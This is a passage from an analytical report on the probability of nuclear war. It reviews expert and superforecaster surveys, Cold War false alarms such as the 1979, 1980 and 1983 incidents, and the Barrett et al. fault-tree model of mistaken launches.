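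In his more recent estimate, *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, by which he means anything from 0.3% to 3%. He rejects 10% because the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without such a war. He also rejects 0.1%, which would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. Assuming one major crisis every 66 years, he expects about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

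The argument against 10% a year is sound, but the one against 0.1% is weaker because it again depends on the odds in a crisis. If each crisis had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, 15 crises would have a 79% chance of producing at least one nuclear war, as Hellman expects, but the rate would be only 0.15% a year. For major crises alone to produce 1% a year, about two in three would have to end in nuclear war, which is worse than Kennedy's odds. If fewer did, the rest of the 1% would have to come from false alarms or from lesser crises, which Hellman lists without giving them numbers.

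*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, October 2022) also tried to allow for changing conditions. It said that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every 15 years before Russia invaded Ukraine and was now playing it once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is an increase from about 1% a year to 17%. At the higher rate, the chance of nuclear war within three years would have been 42%. The war in Ukraine went on for longer than that without one, which is weak evidence that 17% was too high.

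### What experts and forecasters expect

Williams and colleagues collected the earlier surveys of experts before running their own in 2024. The table gives the median forecasts and the annual risk each implies.

| Year | Respondents | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
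| 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War, by 2030 | 6.8% | 0.45% |
| 2022 | 12 experts on catastrophic risk | Loss of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Loss of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

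Superforecasters are people who outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments. The 2005 figure is the highest partly because the question covered attacks by terrorists. The 2015 figure is doubtful because Williams and colleagues also report the same poll's median as 5% over 25 years, or about 0.2% a year.

The 2024 survey is by far the most thorough. To count as experts, participants needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree in the field. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

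The forecasts still varied widely. The middle half of the experts gave answers from 1% to 18.5%, or roughly 0.05% to 1% a year. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%, or 0.007% to 0.11% a year. The median forecast among 401 members of the American public was 10%.

Participants with high forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts mostly cited the lack of nuclear use since 1945 and the deterrent effect of retaliation. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities.

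It is hard to know whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. The evidence that superforecasters are unusually accurate comes mainly from questions that resolved within six months, and this question covers two decades. Williams and colleagues also asked everyone to predict the experts' median answer, since people who are good at this may be more accurate in general. Superforecasters did better at it than the experts themselves. The median forecast was 25% among the third of experts who did worst and 2% among the third who did best. This is a reason to give the very high forecasts less weight, though the link between this skill and accuracy over decades is unproven.

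Only one of the experts surveyed was born in China and five in Russia, and most worked in universities or think tanks, with few from governments. The survey therefore largely left out the people who know most about Chinese and Russian nuclear planning.

A less prominent set of questions in the survey comes closer to measuring r₀, because the questions cover explosions with any number of deaths. Participants estimated the chance of a deliberate, an inadvertent and an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030, excluding tests.

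| Kind of nuclear use | Experts, by 2030 | Experts, per year | Superforecasters, by 2030 | Superforecasters, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.18% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.22% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Accidental or unauthorised | 1.0% | 0.18% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Adding the medians suggests an annual risk of any nuclear use of about 0.6% according to the experts and 0.1% according to the superforecasters, although medians can't strictly be added this way. The superforecasters attribute about three-quarters of the risk to deliberate use, while the experts attribute less than a third to it. A posture change that mainly makes false alarms more dangerous would therefore matter far more if the experts are right.

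### How far to trust the numbers

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a US National Academies committee's review of how the American government analyses nuclear risk, describes risk analysis as especially difficult where there is little or no direct experience. The committee wanted a reliable analysis to state its uncertainties, account for how events depend on each other and cover, at least in principle, every path to the outcome. Hellman's model covers only the path through Cuban-type crises, and a calculation based on the number of years without nuclear use doesn't model any of the paths.

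The National Academies committee found few attempts within the US government to estimate the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was an assessment by Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. That assessment is qualitative and excludes AI, cyber operations, minor conflicts, and accidental or inadvertent launches. The US government is therefore unlikely to have a better, classified estimate of r₀. The committee did not endorse or reject any published probability.

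The published figures are also less independent than they look. The statistical estimates, Hellman's rejection of 10% and many of the low forecasts in the 2024 survey all rely on the same 81 years without nuclear use, so their agreement partly comes from counting the same evidence several times.

A reasonable range for r₀ in the later calculation is 0.1% to 1.2% a year for any nuclear use, with 0.5% as a middle value. The lower end is the superforecasters' total and the upper end is the uniform prior's estimate. The middle value is a judgement, close to the experts' total and the Jeffreys estimate. For a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths, the range is 0.05% to 0.25%, the two medians from the 2024 survey. The false-alarm model's mean of 2% a year is above the range for any nuclear use, but its median of 0.9% is within it.

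The forecasts already include whatever effect the participants expected AI to have, so they may slightly overestimate r₀. Unless that effect is very large, the error is small compared with the width of the ranges.

### Forecasts that bear on posture

The 2024 survey also asked participants how they would revise their forecast of a catastrophe if they knew certain events would happen by 2030. Three of these events resemble what a state worried about AI might fear or do. The brackets show the middle half of the answers.

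| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (experts; superforecasters) | Relative risk, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines become much less reliable because they are easier to detect | 25%; 20% | 1.1 (1.0–2.0) | 1.0 (1.0–1.1) |
| Nuclear weapons and their command systems become much more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats | 60%; 50% | 1.0 (1.0–1.7) | 1.1 (1.0–1.2) |
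| The world has more than 15,000 nuclear warheads | 35%; 10% | 1.1 (1.0–2.0) | 1.1 (1.0–2.0) |

These are small effects for developments that many strategists consider very dangerous. In their main text, Williams and colleagues list more detectable submarines among the events that would leave the median participant's forecast unchanged, but a quarter of the experts thought greater detectability would at least double the risk. The figure for warheads is also less clear than it appears, because one list of the survey's questions gives the threshold as 13,000 in military stockpiles. A total of 15,000 would be 23% more than the world had in January 2026.

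Williams and colleagues warn that these revisions are not estimates of cause and effect. Someone who learned that the world had 15,000 warheads would probably also infer that relations between the nuclear powers had got worse, and would raise the forecast partly for that reason, even though the extra warheads themselves might have added little risk.

There is a smaller error in the other direction. The survey compares the forecast given the event with the participant's overall forecast, which already allows for the event, whereas k requires a comparison with the world without it. If experts think detectable submarines have a 25% chance and would raise the overall forecast by a factor of 1.1, then the forecast without them must be about 0.97 times the overall one. This gives

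k = 1.1 / 0.97 ≈ 1.14

The same correction raises the experts' figure for warheads from 1.1 to about 1.16. The correction is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it shows that the definition makes little difference when the effects are this small.

For policies, the survey asked participants to consider only the policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. These answers are therefore better for estimating k, although some come from very few people.

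| Policy | Relative risk, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| United States ends launch on warning | 0.80 (16 people) | 0.97 (11 people) |
| Russia ends launch on warning | 0.78 (16 people) | 0.94 (11 people) |
| India and Pakistan formally agree to keep warheads apart from land-based missiles | 0.70 (23 people) | 0.95 (1 person) |
| US president loses sole authority to order nuclear use | 0.90 (96 people) | 0.97 (37 people) |
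| Five nuclear powers assess AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk uses | 0.80 (94 people) | 0.93 (37 people) |

If ending American launch on warning would multiply the risk by 0.80, keeping it multiplies the risk by 1/0.80, or 1.25, compared with ending it. The superforecasters' answer implies only 1.03. Applying either figure to China without adjustment would be unsafe, because China's arsenal and warning system are different and the question concerned a posture the United States has had for decades. The answer about India and Pakistan is the survey's closest evidence on alert levels. Both countries already keep their land-based weapons at low alert, so the experts were estimating the value of making sure this continues.

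Under the AI policy, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess AI in their own nuclear command systems. They would still fear an adversary's AI, so most of the 20% reduction that the experts expected would come from preventing errors by AI. The estimate mostly excludes such errors.

Ending the president's sole authority is also only loosely related to predelegation, because it would increase the number of people who must agree to a launch, while predelegation increases the number who can order one. Eight percent of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought ending sole authority would raise the risk by slowing America's response in a crisis and making its deterrent less credible. The survey did not ask about predelegation itself.

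## What false alarms and near misses can tell us

The experts in the 2024 survey put the annual chance of inadvertent nuclear use at 0.22%, about ten times the superforecasters' figure. The history of false alarms in missile warning systems is the most direct evidence on this disagreement. Most of the public record is American and dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s.

### American alarm levels

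The United States watched for missiles with infrared satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors and radars that track missiles in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. When the data might mean an attack, officers held a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the three levels of call. The yearly counts in the table come from the *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) paper on inadvertent war.

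| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number a year, 1977–1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Decide whether a signal is a threat | 43 to 255 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Assess the threat and take first steps to protect forces | 0 or 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Decide how to respond | None known |

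Officers held far more display conferences than this. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones, for harmless events and changes to the sensors, and another 78 for detections that might have threatened North America. The range in the table must cover only the conferences about possible threats, because 78 falls within it and 1,544 is far outside it.

Writers often quote, without a source, a total of 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms between 1977 and 1984. This is almost certainly a count of the conferences on possible threats over those eight years, because it averages 144 a year, which fits the number of those conferences and is far below the number of routine ones. The label "moderately serious" overstates what they were. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon started a display conference whenever NORAD's sensors detected a missile launch, so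 some of the 1,152 were probably real launches, such as Soviet tests, that officers quickly judged harmless.

The count of threat assessment conferences is too low for at least one year. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Brzezinski in a June 1978 memo, *Daily Report Item*, that a computer mistake had just caused the third such conference of the year. Hart and Goldwater list two in 1979 and two in the first half of 1980. Over those 18 months there were 147 display conferences on possible threats, so about 3% of possible threats led to a threat assessment conference.

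There were at least seven threat assessment conferences between the start of 1978 and the middle of 1980, and none led to a missile attack conference. That record sets only a loose upper limit on how likely one was. If each of the seven had independently had a 35% chance of leading to a missile attack conference, there would still have been a 5% chance that none did.

One of the seven nearly went further. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have opened a higher-level call with Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body falling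 out of orbit. The officer was right to hold back, but doing so departed from the procedure, so the counts partly reflect the judgement of whoever was on duty.

The Pentagon also redefined its conferences after the false alarms of June 1980, according to a briefing published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Counts from before and after that change may not be comparable.

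### Four incidents

On 9 November 1979, American warning displays showed a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack was running in a test of NORAD's computers and somehow got into the live display. This corrects the usual account, in which someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, and Baum and colleagues report that officers ended the threat assessment conference after six minutes.

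Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned the alarm was false. His account is second-hand, and its figure of 2,200 missiles differs from the 1,400 in a later National Security Archive publication.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD had no sign of a launch, and command posts were soon showing different numbers of missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check its lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was randomly turning some of the zeros into twos.

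The Pentagon's duty officer opened a threat assessment conference that night partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. Three days later the same fault produced almost identical warnings, and some bomber crews started their engines again. This time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers dealt with it without a threat assessment conference. The same fault is therefore counted at two different conference levels, so the level of a conference is a poor measure of danger.

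According to Podvig (2025), a computer automatically sent the satellite alarm of 26 September 1983 up the Soviet chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov checked the satellite's picture, saw no launch, and reported that he thought the alarm was false. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone above him was preparing to treat it as real. His review, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, is based largely on memoirs and interviews. It corrects the familiar story, repeated by Baum and colleagues, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by not telling his superiors about the alarm.

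Soviet procedure would also have delayed a launch. In peacetime, the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the country's leaders sent a preliminary command that activated the system. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders ordered retaliation. The leaders could also decide not to retaliate.

The same procedure probably still applied on 25 January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators had probably not received the notice. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal through which he could send the preliminary command. Podvig doubts this account. No disinterested source with knowledge of the event has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that, the day after the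 launch, officers showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked.

Podvig's doubt affects the risk estimates because Barrett and colleagues treat 1995 as the only known case in which either country's leaders faced apparently serious signs of attack and decided not to launch. If Yeltsin was never consulted, there are no known cases.

The table lists what else would have had to go wrong in each incident. The totals depend on how finely the steps are divided.

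| Incident | Further failures needed before a launch | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 test software | Duty officers trust the display although no sensor confirms it; NORAD's commander declares an attack; the president orders a launch within minutes | 3 |
| 1980 chip | The same three, with displays that also contradict one another | 3 |
| 1983 satellites | Commanders reject Petrov's assessment; leaders send the preliminary command; someone mistakenly reports nuclear explosions, or leaders decide not to wait for them; leaders order a launch | 4 |
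| 1995 rocket | The last three steps for 1983, plus a mistaken decision to alert the leaders if Yeltsin was not consulted | 3 or 4 |

### Safeguards that fail together

Three remaining safeguards would be very reassuring if they failed independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each fails one time in ten. One serious alarm in 1,000 would then lead to a launch. Now suppose that 1% of alarms happen during a crisis and that each safeguard fails half the time in a crisis. The chance that an alarm leads to a launch becomes

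0.99 × 0.1³ + 0.01 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.0022

This is more than twice as high, and over half of it comes from the 1% of alarms that happen in a crisis.

There is good reason to think that American safeguards would have weakened together. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about how likely an attack was. Signs of attack from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single false signal from a satellite or radar could be enough. NORAD might even have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have caused it.

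Requiring two types of sensor to agree has limits even in calm periods. Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that this removes errors that affect only satellites or only radars, such as the sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm. It doesn't prevent faults elsewhere in the system, such as the faulty chip in 1980, or alarms over real rockets, which both types of sensor would detect. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

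None of the four incidents happened during a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba, although 1983 was a tense year. But on 28 October 1962, as the Cuban crisis was ending, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. A satellite had appeared unexpectedly while they were running a test tape that simulated an attack, and the other radars that could have checked the report were not operating. The operators discovered the mistake only after the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

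### The dataset of 60 incidents

The Florida alarm is one of 60 events that Baum and colleagues collected as possible routes to nuclear war. They say the list may be the largest of its kind but is probably not comprehensive. One event is the only nuclear war, in 1945. Another 28 are wars or crises in which a state might have chosen to escalate, and 15 are false alarms. The rest include accidents with weapons, unintended escalation, and attempts by terrorists to get a bomb.

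Ten of the 15 false alarms were American, four were Soviet or Russian, one was French, and none were Chinese. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a relatively large share of the incidents involving the United States because it is more open and historians have studied it more. Even so, the American list leaves out the threat assessment conferences of June 1978 and October 1979.

Podvig adds Soviet cases that are also missing. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without warning his superiors. An alarm about a missile attack from China reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a computer processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as though it were real.

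The 60 events also differ too much in seriousness for the number per year to be a useful rate. One is the Cuban missile crisis. Another is a study of nuclear options against the Iraqi army that Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, ordered in 1990. He later said he had not seriously considered using those options. Baum and colleagues did not score how close each event came to nuclear war because experts disagree about it.

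### Signs of danger or of safety

Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Russian and American missile crews have each come close to launching twice, in the four incidents described above. Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the 1980 alarms, concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. People had recognised that the machines' data was false, which was how the system was meant to work. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that there would be more false alarms but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible.

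Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks this lets the organisations off too easily. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the warning system had deeper design problems. The same false alarm could have been much more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, interpret the Cold War's proxy wars similarly. They think none of these wars led to direct war between the superpowers because the risk, which was always high, was managed successfully, though sometimes only barely.

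The number of near misses does surprisingly little to settle this. Suppose a country has n serious false alarms in T years and none leads to a launch. The rate of alarms is n/T. With the uniform prior used earlier for the years without nuclear use, the chance that the next alarm leads to a launch is 1/(n + 2). The estimated launch rate is therefore

(n / T) × 1 / (n + 2)

which approaches 1/T as n grows. Over 40 years, ten alarms give 2.1% a year and 100 alarms give 2.5%. Each extra alarm is another opportunity for disaster, but it is also another success for the safeguards, and the two almost cancel out. These percentages are high only because the uniform prior is so pessimistic about safeguards.

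We can learn more from why people dismissed the alarms. Petrov doubted his partly because a real attack would have involved more than a few missiles. That reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the display showed an attack on the scale he expected. In 1960, the rising moon triggered a missile warning from a new American radar in Greenland, and NORAD dismissed it partly because the Soviet leader was visiting New York. No sensor data supported the 1979 and 1980 alarms, which was a sounder reason for doubt because it did not depend on political circumstances. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that the 1979 alarm would have been much more serious if communications with the radars had been down.

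Distrust of the equipment was another safeguard. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because staff at the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig thinks unreliable warning systems made Soviet officers sceptical of alarms. If so, better equipment might produce fewer false alarms but make officers more likely to believe the ones that remained.

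Both sides are partly right. The incidents are good evidence that safeguards can stop a single error in calm conditions, but poor evidence of how they would handle an error during a crisis or two errors at once. Much of the remaining risk probably comes from such cases.

### Missing evidence

Governments have kept much of the record secret. In 1979, sources told the *New York Times* that the November alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, although Brzezinski had received a call about it. National Security Archive documents indicate that in a smaller alarm on 28 May 1980, a display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The public did not learn of that alarm until 2012. The record is also incomplete because, as Hart and Goldwater found, nobody before June 1980 recorded how often computer or communications faults produced false data. NORAD officials guessed that it happened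 two or three times a year.

Almost no documents on Soviet incidents exist. Podvig calls the record fragmentary but thinks it holds enough information to give fairly high confidence that the most serious incidents are known. Undiscovered minor alarms, like known ones, would hardly change the estimated risk, but an undiscovered case in which leaders seriously considered launching would change it a great deal.

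The selection effect that applies to the years without nuclear war also applies to false alarms. If four serious false alarms each had a 10% chance of causing a war that left no historians, the chance of surviving all four would be 66%. If each had only a 0.1% chance, survival would be almost certain. In both cases, any historian who exists will find four alarms and no war. Baum and colleagues think that allowing for this should raise estimates of the risk. The effect is probably stronger for false alarms than for nuclear use in general, because leaders who believed a massive attack was coming might respond with a large part of their arsenal.

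### What applies to today's systems

The US record suggests a rate of tens to hundreds of possible threats and perhaps one to three threat assessment conferences a year with equipment from around 1980. It also gives some idea of how long officers needed to recognise an error. The conference in June 1978 took seven minutes and the one in November 1979 took six. Both are shorter than the 30-minute flight of a missile from the Soviet Union, but longer than the "four or five minutes" that Odom thought remained in October 1979.

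Current American rates could be higher or lower. NORAD fixed several of the faults it found in 1980. It stopped using the attack format for test messages, and under most conditions the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors before alerting bomber crews. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Computers have changed greatly since then, and so have the missiles and space rockets that sensors have to identify.

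The record does not provide a reliable figure for the chance that leaders would launch in response to a serious false alarm, because at most one case, the disputed one from 1995, reached a leader. Any model that includes this probability has to rely on judgement to estimate it.

Russian and Soviet sources describe individual incidents but give no yearly counts. The safeguards may also have changed, because since 2020 Russia's nuclear doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at the country. Podvig suspects the basic procedure is still the Soviet one. But if Russia no longer waits for nuclear explosions, a repeat of the 1983 alarm would need three further failures, instead of four, to lead to nuclear use.

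There are no public counts of Chinese false alarms. Using the American figures would mean assuming that China has similar sensors and similar rules for raising an alarm. New warning systems may be especially prone to error. The Greenland radar was new when it produced a false alarm in 1960, and the Soviet satellites had been formally in service for only nine months when they produced the 1983 alarm. China's early-warning satellites are also fairly new. But for a false alarm to cause a launch, it would probably have to last long enough for crews to mate warheads to the missiles, since most Chinese missiles are not kept armed. China would lose that protection for any missiles it armed in peacetime and planned to launch on warning.

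## How a false alarm could lead to a launch

The yearly chance of nuclear use from false alarms depends on how many occur and how often one would get past every remaining safeguard. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues estimated this chance for the United States and Russia by modeling false alarms from the first sensor reading to a leader's decision. Their mean estimate was a 2% chance per year of a mistaken launch by either country. That figure depends heavily on how likely leaders would be to act on an alarm, and there is almost no evidence about this.

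### Models from the 1980s

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the minutes between an alarm and a launch. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless their country adopted launch on warning, which both superpowers seemed to expect to do in a serious crisis. Using the American alarm counts, they estimated that about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

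They did not estimate how often such crises happen, so their figure is not an annual probability. If one crisis happened every 50 years and every such alarm led to a launch, the annual probability of a launch would be about 1%.

A year earlier, a US Navy lieutenant had reached very different numbers in a master's thesis. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, assumed that serious false alarms happen about once a year. Under launch on warning, any one of them could start a war if the president acted on it, so the expected wait for a war could be as short as a year. Under launch under attack, false alarms from two types of sensor would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time she allowed for carrying out a launch order. For a missile with a flight time of 30 minutes, the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes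 in a year, so the chance of this is

1 − e^(−27/525,600) ≈ 0.00005

and the expected wait is about 19,500 years.

The second figure is reliable only if the two alarms are independent, which they would not be if a real rocket or a fault in shared equipment triggered both. But Marsh also identified a weakness in earlier work by Sennott and Crissey, who had counted every missile display conference as a false alarm. They had also assumed that a country would automatically retaliate if it did not resolve one in time, although a person would still have to decide whether to do so.

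Barrett and colleagues took their decision times from the 1986 model. They added the frequency of crises, the chance that officers would pass an alarm to the country's leaders, and the chance that the leaders would launch.

### The path of one alarm

The 2013 model is a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Its three levels of alarm match the three American conferences. A minor alarm leads to a missile display conference. The alarm becomes serious if a second type of sensor confirms it, and top-level if officers then have high confidence that the attack is real. The model assumes that Russia has equivalent steps and the same alarm rates as the United States.

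In calm periods, only a serious alarm can become a top-level one, but in a crisis a minor alarm can too if officers have not resolved it by the time a decision is due. This reflects Blair's account of how little sensor data NORAD would have needed in a crisis. Barrett later described how this could happen in Russia. A satellite detects flares near the American missile fields, and debris destroys the satellite before anyone can find out what the flares were. The operators would be worried in calm times, but in a crisis they might suspect sabotage.

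The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at random, independently and at a steady average rate. If only a fraction p of alarms get past a safeguard, those alarms are also a Poisson process, with a rate p times as high. Statisticians call this thinning. Rates from separate causes still add, so if alarms of type i arise at rate xᵢ and must pass safeguards that fail with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on, the rate of launches is

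x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

Because safeguards can fail together, each probability has to allow for the failures before it.

For calm periods, the formula becomes

serious alarms a year × chance of promotion to top level × chance of launch

For crises, the calculation starts from minor alarms and needs two more factors. One is the share of the year that the countries spend in crisis, which is the number of crises a year multiplied by their average length in years. The other is the chance that officers fail to resolve a minor alarm in time. If resolving one takes y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is

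e^(−w/y)

The table applies this to the model's most likely decision times in a crisis, with y set to its average of 3.5 minutes.

| Country receiving the alarm | Apparent source of the attack | Decision time, w | Chance the alarm is unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missile | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| United States | Submarine | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Russia | Land-based missile | 16 minutes | 1% |
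| Russia | Submarine | About 0 | Nearly 100% |

An alarm that seems to come from a nearby submarine is therefore far more dangerous than one that seems to come from a distant silo. Marsh reached a similar conclusion by adding up the time each step would take. She estimated that a president would have 13.5 to 20.5 minutes to respond to a land-based missile, but at most 2.5 minutes for one launched from a submarine.

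The formula assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, which means that an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is no harder to resolve than a new one. In practice, the alarms that last are probably the confusing ones, so the model may underestimate how many would outlast a decision time of 16 or 20 minutes. Barrett and colleagues chose the distribution mainly for mathematical reasons and suggest checking it against data.

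### What goes into the model

Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range and let a computer draw values from the ranges 10,000 times.

| Input | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Crises a year | 0 to 0.06, most likely 0.02 | 0.027 |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | 21.5 days |
| Minor alarms a year in each country | 43 to 255 | 143 |
| Serious alarms a year in each country | 0 or 2 | 0.86 |
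| Mean time to resolve a minor alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Chance that an apparent attack is from land rather than from a submarine | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Chance of launch after a top-level alarm in calm | 0 to 1, weighted towards 0 | 1/3 |
| Chance of launch after a top-level alarm in a crisis | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

The crisis frequency comes from Hellman's count of one Cuban-type crisis in 50 years, and his three possible triggers set the upper limit. Crises in the model last from 13 days, the time between American leaders learning of the missiles in Cuba and the agreement that removed them, to 30 days, the time American forces spent on heightened alert. The model applies American alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 to both countries for the whole period from 1975 to 2012.

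The model again uses the uniform prior to estimate how often a safeguard fails when nobody has seen it fail, so the average chance of failure after n successes is 1/(n + 2). No American or Russian leader is known to have faced a top-level false alarm in a crisis, so n is 0 and the average chance of a launch is 1/2. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues count the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as one case in which a leader did not launch, so n is 1 and the average is 1/3. These averages come almost entirely from the prior, which would give a chance of 1/2 for any decision that nobody had ever faced.

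The model also includes nuclear terrorist attacks that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. To get their rate, it multiplies an estimate from the 2005 survey of security experts by three probabilities that could each be anything from 0 to 1. These attacks cause few top-level alarms, at a median rate of 0.06% a year, compared with 1% for ordinary false alarms. The model assumes that terrorists would not time their attack to coincide with a crisis, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

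### The results, rebuilt by hand

Barrett and colleagues ran two versions of the model. In the base case, leaders might launch in response to a false alarm at any time. In the other, they never believe an alarm during a calm period, so all the risk comes from crises.

| Annual chance of a mistaken launch | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
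| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of runs combine several dangerous values. If the model's assumptions are right, the mean is the better estimate of next year's chance of a launch, since those dangerous values might be the correct ones.

A rough reconstruction shows where the 2% comes from. It multiplies averages, whereas the model works with whole distributions, so it can only be approximate. At 0.86 serious alarms a year in each of two countries, about 63 would have happened over the model's 37 years. If none had become a top-level alarm, the average chance of promotion would be 1/(63 + 2). The calm-period risk is then

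2 × 0.86 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.9% a year

This matches the gap of about one percentage point between the two means. That it also equals the base case's median is a coincidence.

The crisis half takes more steps. An average of 0.027 crises a year, each lasting 21.5 days, puts the two countries in crisis for about 0.16% of the time. With 286 minor alarms a year between them, about 0.45 a year would fall in a crisis. Averaged over all the decision times, roughly a third of these would still be unresolved when time ran out, or about 0.15 a year. If the model estimates promotion in a crisis in the same way as in calm, it assumes that about six such alarms have already passed without promotion since 1975, which gives a chance of about 1/8. The result is

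0.15 × 1/8 × 1/2 ≈ 0.9% a year

which is close to the published mean of 1%.

In the model, half of the risk therefore falls in 0.16% of the time, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. Dividing the 1% a year by 0.027 crises a year gives about 0.37 mistaken launches per crisis, or roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one. That is near the low end of Kennedy's odds for the Cuban crisis, which were between one in three and even, but his odds covered war by any route and the model's cover only false alarms.

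The crisis half may also assume that six alarms passed harmlessly during crises, although by the model's own definition there was no American–Russian crisis between 1975 and 2012. Replacing the six with zero would raise the chance of promotion from about 1/8 to 1/2 and the crisis risk from 1% to about 4% a year. This depends on the reconstruction being right about how the model treats crises.

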